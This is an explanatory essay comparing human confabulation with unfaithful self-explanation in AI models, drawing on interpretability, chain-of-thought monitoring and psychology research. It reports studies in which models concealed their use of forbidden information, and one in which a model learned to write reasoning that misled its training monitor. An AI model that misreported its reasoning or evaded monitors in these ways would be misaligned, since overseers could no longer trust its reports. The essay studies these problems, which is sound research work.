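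A model's individual neurons are hard to interpret because most of them do several unrelated jobs. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for part of the model, with 30 million components that are easier to interpret. They used it to draw a graph of which components influenced which on a particular question, then removed the less important ones and grouped and labelled the rest by hand. Each stage can introduce mistakes. Even with addition, the researchers mislabelled some components. For example, they at first labelled the table entry for 6 and 9 as a component for any sum ending in 5.

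The method also does little to explain attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a model uses, because the graph takes attention as given. For some questions, this leaves out an important part of the explanation. When the researchers asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and gave it three options, the graph showed that Haiku chose B because it had internally marked B as correct, but not how it had identified 1945 as the right year.

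Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the questions they tried, and that the published examples are successes. Even those examples cover only a small part of what the model was doing. The addition case therefore shows that a model can misdescribe its method, but not how often models do so.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, add that a graph of this kind describes the replacement, and applies to the original only if the two work in the same way. Matching outputs don't establish that, since different mechanisms can give the same answers, which is why the interventions are so important. In another of Anthropic's examples, the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph showed a step through Texas before the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced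 the pattern for Texas with the one for California, the original model answered Sacramento. The swap would probably have failed if the graph had been wrong about the Texas step. Šekrst and Geld consider this kind of test the best standard available, although the patterns that the researchers manipulate still come from the replacement. It also takes people a lot of work to trace each question.

### When written steps do the work

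Haiku described its method only after answering, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and can help produce it. In the usual design, a model passes text through a fixed number of layers to produce each word, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence before writing something. Once it has written an intermediate result, it can use that result as input for the next step.

If a model can solve a problem only by writing out steps, then the steps must help produce the solution. This makes them more like thinking aloud than like a reply to "How did you do that?" A simple test of whether a model needs its steps is to make it answer immediately and see whether it still gets the problem right.

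Lindsey and colleagues traced several chains of thought to see whether the written steps reported real calculations. In one, Haiku needed the square root of 64 as part of a longer calculation. It did calculate that this was 8, and it reached the correct final answer whatever answer the user suggested. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which is much harder. The written steps again looked like working, but the researchers found no evidence of a real calculation, so the value was probably a guess. The trigonometry problem in which the model worked backwards from a hint used the same cosine.

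The cosine examples also show why difficulty does not guarantee a faithful chain of thought. When a problem is too hard for the model even with written steps, the model may write steps that only look like a solution. The argument from necessity applies to problems that the model can solve only with written steps.

Even then, the steps may not tell the reader everything. A pupil's long division shows how she divided, but not why she thought the problem called for division. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested the argument on four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. It distinguishes several levels of necessity, based on how much the model needs its chain of thought to reach the answer. At three of these levels, it found cases where the text did not reveal what a monitor needed to know. A monitor is a person or program that reads the reasoning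 to check what the model is doing.

Models also sometimes give the right answer after writing out steps that could not have led to it. Barez and colleagues cite work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that models working on very hard problems from the Putnam mathematics competition occasionally made nonsensical simplifications and still gave the correct solution. A reader would have to check the steps to notice this, and even then would not learn how the model had got the answer.

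*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) explains that models do use a chain of thought to carry out steps in sequence, but training shapes the text to help produce the answer, not to give a complete account of how the model reached it. Similarly, a person doing rough working writes down what she needs to finish the calculation, and a reader who wants to know more has to ask her.

Chains of thought are still informative in practice. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading them in realistic settings caught more misbehaviour than watching only the models' actions. Longer chains were typically more revealing, and the most capable models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. Longer chains may reveal more because they contain more of the working, but they also give a monitor more text to search for clues.

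### Models that need fewer written steps

A weakness of the argument from necessity is that a problem that needs written steps today may not need them next year. People's skills change similarly when practice removes the steps they could once report.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) says that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

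One of these properties is the need to write things down. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures for maths problems that models solved without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best of the earlier models AISI tested managed only problems estimated to take about 6 minutes. Most people would need paper for a 40-minute maths problem, so such a model could solve problems far harder than 36 plus 59 and leave a reader no working to check.

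In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how different parts of a model's development affect its ability to reason without a chain of thought. This ability improved as the underlying model got better at predicting text, as measured by lower perplexity, and with some changes to the model's design. They also found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains.

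Wang and colleagues call these abilities "imperfect proxies" for how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning. A model that can solve a problem without writing anything may still write out its steps faithfully, and one that can control its chain of thought when told to may not do so otherwise. But they conclude that as models become more intelligent, their chains of thought will become harder to monitor.

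If they are right about prediction, the problem will be hard to avoid, because improving text prediction is also one of the main ways developers make models more capable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that perplexity correlates strongly with what models can do without written reasoning, and calls on the leading developers to publish both figures. This correlation doesn't show that better prediction is the cause, since newer models differ in many other ways, but we would expect it if models that predict text better can do more of the work before they write their first word.

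Written reasoning can still be faithful, but there will be fewer problems where researchers can be sure the model had to write out its steps, so they will need to test more often whether the steps affected the answer. Training may help. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a method that made models' chains of thought more useful for predicting their behaviour on three safety benchmarks, and made the written reasoning affect that behaviour more often. The method worked both on models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative and on models they had not altered.

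## Why do people give reasons that did not move them?

Ericsson and Simon's theory explains why people cannot report causes they never attended to, but not why they give a false reason instead of saying they don't know. There are four main explanations for this. Some concern how the mind comes up with a false reason and others concern what the speaker gains by giving one, so more than one could be right.

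### Making sense of what one has just done

In the 1970s, the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied people who explained their own actions without knowing what had prompted them. To treat these patients' severe epilepsy, surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the brain's hemispheres. The left hemisphere usually controls speech and the right hand, and it receives what the eyes see to the right of centre. The right hemisphere controls the left hand and receives what the eyes see to the left. After the operation, an experimenter can show each hemisphere a picture that the other does not receive.

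Gazzaniga describes their best-known test in Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998):

1. The left hemisphere receives a picture of a chicken's foot and the right hemisphere a picture of a snowstorm.
2. The patient points to the smaller pictures that go with what he saw. His right hand picks a chicken and his left hand picks a shovel, so both are correct.
3. The experimenter asks why his left hand is pointing to the shovel.
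4. Only the left hemisphere can talk, and it has no information about the snow. The patient says that the shovel is for cleaning out the chicken shed.

A patient known as P.S. could also read with his right hemisphere. LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020) recall in *A little history goes a long way* that when the researchers showed that hemisphere the words "stand up", he stood. When they asked him why, he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch."

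Gazzaniga and LeDoux called the process behind these answers the interpreter. Gazzaniga thinks that everyone's left hemisphere constantly looks for reasons why things happen, which helps people cope when the same things happen again. This habit can also cause mistakes. In a test by George Wolford, people guess whether a light will appear at the top or bottom of a screen. It appears at the top 80% of the time, in random order, so always guessing "top" would be right 80% of the time. People look for a pattern instead and are right only 68% of the time. Guessing "top" on a random 80% of turns would be expected to give the same score, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. According to Gazzaniga, the right hemisphere sticks with "top", as rats do, while the left always forms a theory about the sequence.

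### How much split-brain patients can show

Few people have had this operation, and P.S. was unusual even among them. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A Divided Mind*, report that he had severe convulsions at about age two, and that his right hemisphere had more language than any other split-brain patient's. It could answer questions by spelling words with Scrabble letters. They warned that his case showed what can exist, "rather than what necessarily exists normally". Gazzaniga later concluded that most people's right hemispheres cannot handle even basic language, so researchers could give very few patients the "stand up" test. The shovel test avoids this problem because it uses only pictures.

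Researchers also disagree about how completely the operation separates the hemispheres. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, report that patients can say whether and where something appeared across their whole field of view, and can respond with either hand. Patients who said in early tests that they saw nothing on the left may have meant that they couldn't identify what was there. *The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited* (2017) argues that such a patient is one conscious agent with divided perception. Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) reply that the hemispheres could be giving each other cues, perhaps as slight as an eye movement. De Haan and colleagues think the evidence cannot yet settle whether these patients have one mind or two. The extent of the surgery also matters. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* describes a patient who kept only a small part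 of his corpus callosum and showed no sign of separation.

These disputes matter more for theories of consciousness than for confabulation. Even if the patient in the shovel test had a single mind and sensed that something had appeared on his left, he evidently couldn't say that it was snow. It is less clear how firmly he believed what he said about the chicken shed. He may only have been guessing why his hand was pointing at a shovel, in which case he wasn't confabulating.

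It is less clear whether the same explanation applies to healthy people. LeDoux and Gazzaniga drew on the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people dislike a mismatch between what they expect and what happens, and try to get rid of it. As far as P.S. could tell, he had not decided to do what his body did, and giving a reason removed the mismatch. The shoppers in the stocking experiment had no such mismatch to remove. They had just chosen a pair of stockings, and nothing about the choice seemed to need explaining until an interviewer asked. An interpreter could still have supplied their reasons, but in their case "interpreter" is little more than a name for the fact that people come up with reasons.

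### Justifying oneself to others

Perhaps the shoppers gave reasons because someone had asked for them. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, makes a similar argument about morality. In his view, people usually feel at once that an act is wrong, and only then start to reason, more like a lawyer than a judge, mainly to justify their judgement to others.

Haidt's best-known evidence comes from a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Haidt and two colleagues told such stories to 30 people, and an interviewer argued against every objection they raised. At first, 20% said that what Julie and Mark did was OK. By the end, 32% did, so about two thirds still condemned it. Many said something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just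 know it's wrong", a state that Haidt calls moral dumbfounding.

People who say this admit that they have no reason to give, so they are not confabulating. The reasons they gave earlier are more likely to be confabulations. Some participants objected that inbreeding is dangerous. When the interviewer reminded them about the contraception, they dropped the objection but kept their judgement. If the danger of inbreeding alone had made them condemn the act, they should have changed their minds.

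Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that the reasons people gave for condemning the siblings' incest did move them. Participants tended not to believe that it was harmless, even though the story said so. In one of the paper's studies, 24 students rated how believable they found parts of the story. They largely accepted that Julie and Mark would keep their secret, but found it much harder to believe that the relationship would be unharmed. Once an interviewer has declared that no harm was done, however, a polite participant can hardly keep bringing it up. Other people think incest is wrong in itself or a sign of bad character, and the siblings' use of contraception doesn't answer either objection.

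Royzman and colleagues also found that they could manoeuvre participants who held such reasons into showing all the usual signs of dumbfounding, but the participants later took those responses back. After accounting for participants' beliefs about harm and about what makes an act wrong, the researchers estimated the rate of dumbfounding at about zero.

McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reply in *Just wrong?* that this method excludes too many people, because it doesn't count people as dumbfounded if they endorse a reason the researchers offer. They estimate that half of these exclusions were mistaken. Using their own criteria, which they say were wrong less than 10% of the time, they still found some dumbfounding, though it may be less common than Haidt's figures suggest.

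This seems a fair criticism. As with Ericsson and Simon's leading questions, people can agree with a reason that had never crossed their minds. Even a reason they sincerely believe may not be what produced their judgement. Royzman and colleagues came closer to testing what produces it in 2009. They found that people who thought the siblings' act harmful were more likely to condemn it, while people who were easily disgusted were not. This counts against Haidt's suggestion that a flash of disgust produces the judgement. But the finding is only a correlation, and people may expect harm from an act because they already condemn it.

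McHugh and colleagues suggest that people can learn that something is wrong just from how others treat it. People rarely discuss taboo acts, so they may never hear the arguments. In 2016, for example, a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject, without debate, a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults. On this view, someone can hold a firm moral judgement without having learned a justification for it, so she has to invent one when asked.

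Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber extended the idea from morality to reasoning in general in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011). They argue that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and evaluate others' arguments. If so, we would expect people to look for reasons that support their own side, accept weak ones, and judge other people's arguments more strictly.

Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), using a trick adapted from choice blindness experiments. Participants wrote arguments for their answers to reasoning problems, then judged arguments that supposedly came from other people, one of which was their own. Among those who didn't notice this, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected the argument they had written. They were more likely to reject it if their answer had been wrong, so they were not simply being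 harsh.

People this lenient with their own arguments may well settle for the first reason that would satisfy a listener. An interviewer would accept the quality of the stockings as a reason for choosing them, but not their position. This would explain why confabulated reasons often sound sensible. However, people also rationalise when nobody is listening. Mercier and Sperber could reply that these people are preparing for a future audience, but that makes the theory hard to test. The experiment also tested how people judge their own arguments about logic problems, which doesn't show that they are wrong about their own motives.

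### Rationalising for one's own benefit

The psychologist Fiery Cushman thinks private rationalising has its own use. In *Rationalization is Rational* (2020), he points out that much of what people do comes from habits, instincts and social norms rather than from working out what would be best. These sources can contain useful information that people have never put into words. When people rationalise, they work out which beliefs and desires would have made their action sensible, then adopt them and can use them in later reasoning.

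Suppose a cook always rinses her rice because her mother did. When a guest asks why, she says that rinsing removes starch, which would make the grains stick together. She had never thought about starch, so this is not why she rinses rice. But what she said about starch is true, and now she can work out that she shouldn't rinse rice for a risotto, which is supposed to be sticky.

Cushman's case is largely theoretical. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* cites several studies in which people adjusted their preferences to fit their choices, liking the chosen option more and the rejected one less, although others have disputed this. But these findings don't show that the adjustment helps people. A shopper who picks the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and concludes that it was the best made has formed a false belief. Rationalising improves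 later decisions only if people's habits and instincts are right often enough about things their conscious beliefs miss. To test this, researchers would have to compare the later decisions of people who had explained their habits with those of people who had not.

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Cushman's article with replies from other researchers, some of whom agreed that rationalisation is useful but disagreed about how. Jake Quilty-Dunn argued that people rationalise to protect their image of themselves as competent, moral and consistent, which helps them stay motivated. That would explain why rationalisations tend to flatter the people who give them. If Cushman were right, one might expect people to conclude that they had acted out of laziness or spite almost as often as out of better motives. Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka argued that rationalising can benefit people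 even when it makes their beliefs less accurate, because people who rationalise are more predictable and so more attractive to cooperate with.

### Giving a reason as making a commitment

Philosophers including Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki have developed a related idea, that people who state their own beliefs and reasons are partly committing themselves to act accordingly. Imagine a lecturer who says he took marks off an essay because it was late. If he then accepts a friend's late essay without a penalty, his students won't conclude that he had misread his own mind. They will accuse him of being unfair. He therefore has a motive to make the reason true from now on, whether or not it was true of the first essay. (Some philosophers think this kind of self-regulation distinguishes people from AI systems.)

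If this is right, people who defend a choice they never made should start to behave as if they had made it. One sign of this is that people often stick with a swapped face when they choose again, a finding Wu also cites.

During a Swedish general election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, asked people how they meant to vote and surveyed them on issues that divided the left and right coalitions. They then secretly altered the answers to put each person in the opposite camp, and asked people to explain the altered answers. People detected no more than 22% of the alterations, and 92% accepted the overall score based on them. When asked again about voting, 48% were willing to consider switching coalitions, compared with no more than 10% of voters in opinion polls. The 48% includes people who were undecided both before and after the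 experiment, so it overstates how many people the altered answers affected.

Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017). Participants were less confident in the altered answers than in their real ones, even when they had not noticed the alteration.

Even where intentions do change, giving reasons may not be the cause. The Swedish voters also saw a false summary of their own opinions. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback on a survey made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least for a moment, and suggests that they interpreted their own answers as they might interpret someone else's. If so, they drew a conclusion from false evidence, and their attitudes could have changed without any commitment.

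*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg and colleagues, 2018) is the best test of whether giving reasons changes people's attitudes. The researchers altered the political answers of 140 people. One group only had to confirm the altered answers, while the other also had to argue for them. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. A week later, both groups' attitudes had shifted towards the false answers, but the shift was considerably larger among those who had given arguments. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same results.

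So stating reasons does seem to add something, but commitment might not be why. Someone who thinks up arguments for a policy may persuade herself with them. Researchers could separate these possibilities by having some people give their arguments to another person and others write them down in private. If commitment is responsible, the change should be greater when someone else is listening.

These experiments also measured whether people kept the position they had defended, which is not quite what the theory predicts. The lecturer committed himself to a reason, which would apply to new cases as well. The equivalent test would show new pairs of faces to someone who had praised a swapped face for its dark hair, and measure whether she now chose dark-haired women more often.

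### What a false reason can still do

On each of these accounts, a stated reason can be useful even if it is not what moved the person who gave it. Only some of these uses depend on what that person does afterwards.

| What the reason does | Does it depend on the speaker's later conduct? |
|---|---|
| Makes her behaviour make sense to her | No. It only has to satisfy her at the time. |
| Shows a listener that the act was justified | No. The listener can check the argument against the facts. |
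| Protects her reputation or her view of herself | Partly. She can lose that protection by acting inconsistently later. |
| Turns a habit into a belief she can reason with | Yes. The belief has to guide her later decisions, and usually has to be true. |
| Lets other people predict and rely on her | Yes. She has to act as the reason would lead them to expect. |

A reason that didn't move the speaker can still be useful to the listener, but the listener may also want to know what did. Suppose a manager tells a rejected applicant that he lacked experience. If she applies that standard to everybody from then on, he knows what to work on before he applies again. But if she actually rejected him because of his accent, he still doesn't know why he didn't get the job, and he has no way of knowing that he was treated unfairly.

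## Do AI models learn unfaithful explanation from people?

Some explanations for human confabulation could also apply to AI models. A split-brain patient lacks the information that guided his left hand when he explains what it did, and a model may likewise explain a decision without using information about how it made that decision. People also choose reasons that will satisfy a listener, and developers train models to write responses that people approve of. Models may also copy what people say about similar decisions, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain themselves with widely shared ideas.

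### Three routes and what they predict

| Route | Why the explanation is unfaithful | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The model repeats what people say about similar decisions. | Training on different human explanations |
| Structure | The process that writes the explanation does not use information about the process that decided. | Better access to that information, with the same training text |
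| Reward | Training favours explanations that convince a judge. | A judge with other tastes, or one who can check the cause |

The routes also predict different mistakes. A model that copies people should describe steps that only people take and leave out causes that people seldom mention. If the problem comes from structure, the quality of the human explanations should make little difference. Under the reward route, models should mostly hide the causes the judge dislikes, and hide them more as training goes on.

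Strictly speaking, models learn unfaithful explanation from people only if they copy it. If the cause is structural, people and models have similar faults for similar reasons but developed them independently. Reward is an intermediate case because the judges are often people, or programs that imitate people's preferences, but any judge that sees only the text could have the same effect.

Finding that an explanation is unfaithful doesn't show which route produced it. For example, *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) tested models that score teaching against a rubric, and found that the sentences language models cited in their rationales had limited and inconsistent influence on the scores. Any of the three routes could have led to that result.

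### Explaining a game as a player would

Some researchers have copied human explanations on purpose. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, introduced "AI rationalization", which explains what a program does as if a person had done it. Their program played *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river by jumping between logs. The researchers collected 225 moves with explanations from twelve people who thought aloud while playing. From these they wrote rules for generating similar sentences, then trained a translation network to turn a move and the game states before and after it into a sentence.

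The network chose a sentence of the right type for 69% to 80% of moves, depending on the map, while always choosing the most common type would have been right for 17% to 20%. These figures measure whether the sentence suited the situation, not whether it gave the program's reason for the move. The network had little basis for giving that reason, because its input did not include the values the program had assigned to the possible moves. The researchers acknowledged this, but argued that people do not always have access to their own reasons either, and that we still accept their explanations as giving some insight.

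In a later version, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, trained the network directly on players' words. The game paused for ten seconds after each move while the player explained it aloud. The network learned to produce explanations such as "I moved right to be more centered", followed by a remark about having more time to react to cars. A person may well move right for that reason, but a program that has learned by trial and error which moves tend to score well does not think about its reaction time. Central positions may still have scored well because they leave more time to react. The explanation could therefore justify the move well but misdescribe how the program chose it.

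One version of the network that generated explanations saw the whole board, although a program can learn to play well from a seven-by-seven window of squares. If the playing program saw only that window, the network could explain a move by citing a lorry the program had no information about. Ehsan and colleagues also renamed the method "rationale generation", partly because "rationalization" suggests making excuses.

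These systems show that copying can produce convincing explanations that have no connection to the decision. However, they don't show whether that lack of connection comes from copying or from the systems' structure, since the designers also built the explaining part without access to the deciding part.

### What do human explanations record?

Researchers have collected human explanations on a much larger scale. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of explanations, most of them written or marked up by people. Developers use these datasets to supplement other training data and to teach models to explain their answers. They also use them to check whether a model's explanations resemble human ones, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

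One of the largest is *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), built from about 570,000 pairs of sentences. In each pair, the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For instance, "A man is touching a truck" follows from "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck", and the explanation is that leaning over the truck implies touching it. Another dataset, ECQA, has explanations for 10,962 multiple-choice questions about common sense.

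The people who wrote the e-SNLI explanations received each pair of sentences with its label already assigned and explained why the label was right. They first had to highlight the important words, then use at least half of them in the explanation. For pairs where the second sentence neither followed from the first nor contradicted it, they could highlight words only in the second. The researchers preferred a general statement such as "Anyone can knit, not just women", which made sense on its own, to "It cannot be inferred they are women".

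So these explanations are justifications, like Swati's reason for picking her stockings, and the people who wrote them were not confabulating. The problem arises when a model learns to write the same type of sentence and a reader takes it as a report of how the model decided.

Camburu and colleagues' data also show how a model could choose an answer for one reason and give another in its explanation. Certain words in the second sentence help predict the label. "Nobody" and "sleeping", for example, appear mostly in contradictions. A model that saw only the second sentence got 66 of 100 labels right, but only about 7 of 100 explanations. Camburu and colleagues concluded that it is much harder to produce a correct explanation from such clues than a correct label. But a model that sees both sentences could still use the clues to choose the label and learn to write the explanation separately.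 Its explanation would then discuss what the sentences mean, as the human explanations do, and leave out the word that decided the label.

They also tried making the explanation come first. One network wrote an explanation, and a second chose the label from the explanation alone, so the explanation determined the label. But labels were right about 82% of the time and explanations only about 64%, so some flawed explanations still led to the right label. One possible reason is that the wording gives the label away. A network given only the human explanations, without the sentences they explained, could name the label 97% of the time. An explanation can therefore pass on an answer without containing a good reason for it, as the commas and full stops do in Jacovi and Goldberg's example.

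Even when researchers want to know how people reach their judgements, people may not be able to tell them. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) argues that explaining takes more understanding than predicting. For example, most of us know that a car will start when we turn the key but couldn't say in detail why. Tan also cites Nisbett and Wilson, whose results suggest that people may be wrong about how they arrived at a judgement. Tan adds that explanations leave out most steps, and that researchers ask for different things. For film reviews, one study asked people to mark the most important words that would tell someone to see the film, while another asked them to mark every word that reflected the sentiment.

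Some explanations in e-SNLI are also poor. In one example, "The bikers are on a stone road" follows from a sentence that says they are, but the explanation given is that spectators watching bikers on a stone road imply a bike competition, which has nothing to do with the answer. Tan concludes that researchers should not assume human explanations are valid enough for training or evaluating models. That seems right, but better explanations would still justify a label rather than report how a model chose it.

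### Reading a poem aloud

Most of the explanations a modern language model learns from were not written for researchers. They include people's accounts of how they solved a problem or wrote a book. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model from 2024, to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model's answer listed six stages, from brainstorming to revision, and included a claim to have "read the poem aloud several times".

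The model could not read anything aloud, and it had not revised the poem, since it wrote its answer in a single pass. Comșa and Shanahan argue that its description of writing the poem is most likely mimicry of the many human accounts in the training data. They don't count it as introspection, because the model's internal states probably did not cause the description.

A false detail of this type is better evidence of copying than an ordinary omission, just as the same strange mistake on two exams is better evidence of cheating than the same right answer. The detail about reading aloud is hard to explain unless it came from human writing. The carried 1 in Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 may be a similar case.

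The other stages are harder to classify. "Thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" could loosely describe the model activating its internal representation of elephants, and the rhymes in the first lines probably did influence the later ones. Comșa and Shanahan also point out that a newer model, which reasons before it answers, might really make minor adjustments to its wording. The same sentence about revision could then be true, so finding that a model has borrowed an explanation doesn't settle whether it is faithful.

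To avoid this problem, Comșa and Shanahan also asked the model about its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, because people have nothing similar to describe. The model still sometimes confused this with body temperature and said it did not have one.

### Does imitating people make explanations less faithful?

If models learn unfaithful explanation by copying people, they should explain themselves less faithfully when they imitate human explanations. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this directly. It compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of 34 models. The pretrained versions had only learned to predict text, so the researchers showed them ten examples with human explanations, and they continued in the same style. The instruction-tuned versions had been trained further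 to follow instructions and could explain their answers without example explanations. The questions came from e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE, the last of which requires the model to say which of two sentences violates common sense.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question, then checked whether the model's answer changed and whether its new explanation mentioned the word. In one example, a man is sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and the question is whether it follows that the man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large model, answered no with 99.8% confidence. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it answered yes with 93.8% confidence. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, with no mention of "greyish".

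Counting only the important words that an explanation mentions would be a poor measure, because a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question. Siegel and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Repeating everything earns nothing on this measure, but it has a different weakness, which an invented example shows. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 inserted words change the answer:

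| | Mentions of the 20 words that mattered | Mentions of the 980 that did not | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short explanations | 8 (40%) | 98 (10%) | 0.14 |
| Long explanations | 16 (80%) | 490 (50%) | 0.08 |

In both rows, explanations are 30 percentage points more likely to mention a word that mattered than one that did not. The short explanations still score higher because so few words matter that unnecessary mentions are the main thing that lowers the correlation.

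The instruction-tuned models scored higher on ECQA, and the models that imitated people scored higher on e-SNLI. Length probably explains much of this difference. Human explanations are longer than those of instruction-tuned models in ECQA and shorter in e-SNLI, so the group with shorter explanations scored higher on both datasets. When the researchers showed the instruction-tuned models human examples, the models also wrote explanations closer in length to those examples.

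Siegel and colleagues designed another measure that accounts for length by asking a model for explanations of several lengths. It would give both rows of the table the same score. They used it only for instruction-tuned models, because pretrained models don't reliably follow instructions about length. When they plotted the two rates of mention for one family of models, the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of the same size often lay on the same curve. This suggests that the two versions were about equally good at picking out what mattered and differed mainly in how much they wrote.

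Imitating human examples clearly changed how much the models said, but it did not clearly make their explanations less faithful. This counts against the simplest version of the copying route. It also counts somewhat against the reward route, because developers often use human approval in instruction tuning, and the instruction-tuned models were not consistently worse.

This is a weak test of whether models learn unfaithful explanation from people, though. Both versions of each model had already learned from a vast amount of human writing, so the comparison could only measure the effect of ten more examples. Searching for the inserted word also misses synonyms, and would count a statement that the word was irrelevant as a mention.

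Siegel and colleagues also found that larger models were more faithful than smaller ones in the same family. If imitation were the main problem, we might have expected the opposite, since larger models are presumably better at imitating people. But the questions were about common sense, and there may be only one natural way to answer them. A capable model might answer them much as a person would, and the usual human explanation would then happen to be true of the model.

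### Rewarding what a judge can see

Agarwal and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the pressure to make explanations plausible may come at the cost of faithfulness, but they did not test it. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested one way that it could happen. They gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, information that would help it and told it not to use it:

- In the maths task, the prompt included a "math book" with the solution to the problem. The model had to solve the problem without looking at the solutions.
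- In the pronoun task, the model had to choose "his" or "her" in sentences such as one about a client who hears a good review of a toolmaker's services. It had to avoid stereotypes about occupations.

The researchers then removed the solution, or replaced the occupation with a neutral word such as "person", and compared the answers. Even before further training, the model used the forbidden information. Its accuracy was 18 percentage points higher with the solution in the prompt, but the share of its responses that disclosed using it was only 1.6 points higher.

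A reward model that scores answers can read the explanation but can't detect whether the answering model used the solution. In the maths task, it gave correct answers high scores unless the explanation mentioned using the solution, so a model that cheated scored higher if it left this out.

The researchers first used the reward model to pick the best of 16 answers. In the pronoun task, this raised the share of stereotypical answers from 57% to 72%, while admissions rose only from 23% to 30%. In the maths task, accuracy rose from 75% to 94% and admissions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. However, picking the best answer also raised maths accuracy when the solution was missing, and the advantage from having the solution shrank from 18.8 points to 15.0, which makes the maths result weaker evidence.

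They then trained the model to prefer the answers that a reward model ranked highest. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the answer was correct or stereotypical only when the forbidden information was present, and the explanation did not mention that the model had used it. The table gives the percentage of unfaithful explanations, first for the model's single most likely answer and then for the majority of 16 answers. "With disclaimers" means the researchers had checked for cheating and, where they found it, added an admission to the answer before the reward model scored it.

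| | Maths, single | Maths, majority | Pronouns, single | Pronouns, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| Smaller reward model | 25.7 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 9.8 |
| Smaller reward model, with disclaimers | 22.8 | 31.6 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Larger reward model | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Larger reward model, with disclaimers | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |

Ordinary training made explanations less faithful in six of the eight comparisons, although in one of these the change was less than a point. In the pronoun task, training with the smaller reward model made explanations more faithful, so the result depends on the judge's preferences, as the reward route predicts. Giving the judge information about the cause made unfaithful explanations less common in all eight comparisons, though only slightly in maths. This improvement came partly from models relying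 less on the forbidden information and, it seems, partly from their acknowledging it more often.

This is the best evidence for any of the three routes, because the researchers changed the reward and measured the effect. But it comes from small models on two artificial tasks. It shows that reward can make unfaithful explanation worse, but not that reward started it, because the model had already been instruction-tuned and about a quarter of its maths explanations were unfaithful before the experiment began.

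No person judged any of these answers, and the same thing can happen with other automatic judges. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's chain of thought during training, and the model learned to write reasoning that misled the monitor. People may think of a listener when they justify themselves, but a model doesn't need to, because training strengthens whatever text scored well.

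### How much of the fault comes from people?

Models evidently take some false statements about themselves from human writing, but those statements were often true of the people who wrote them. Someone who says that she read her poem aloud is probably telling the truth, and her statement becomes false only when a model that works differently repeats it. A model trained entirely on the writing of people with perfect self-knowledge could make the same false claims, so the fact that people confabulate does little to explain why models do.

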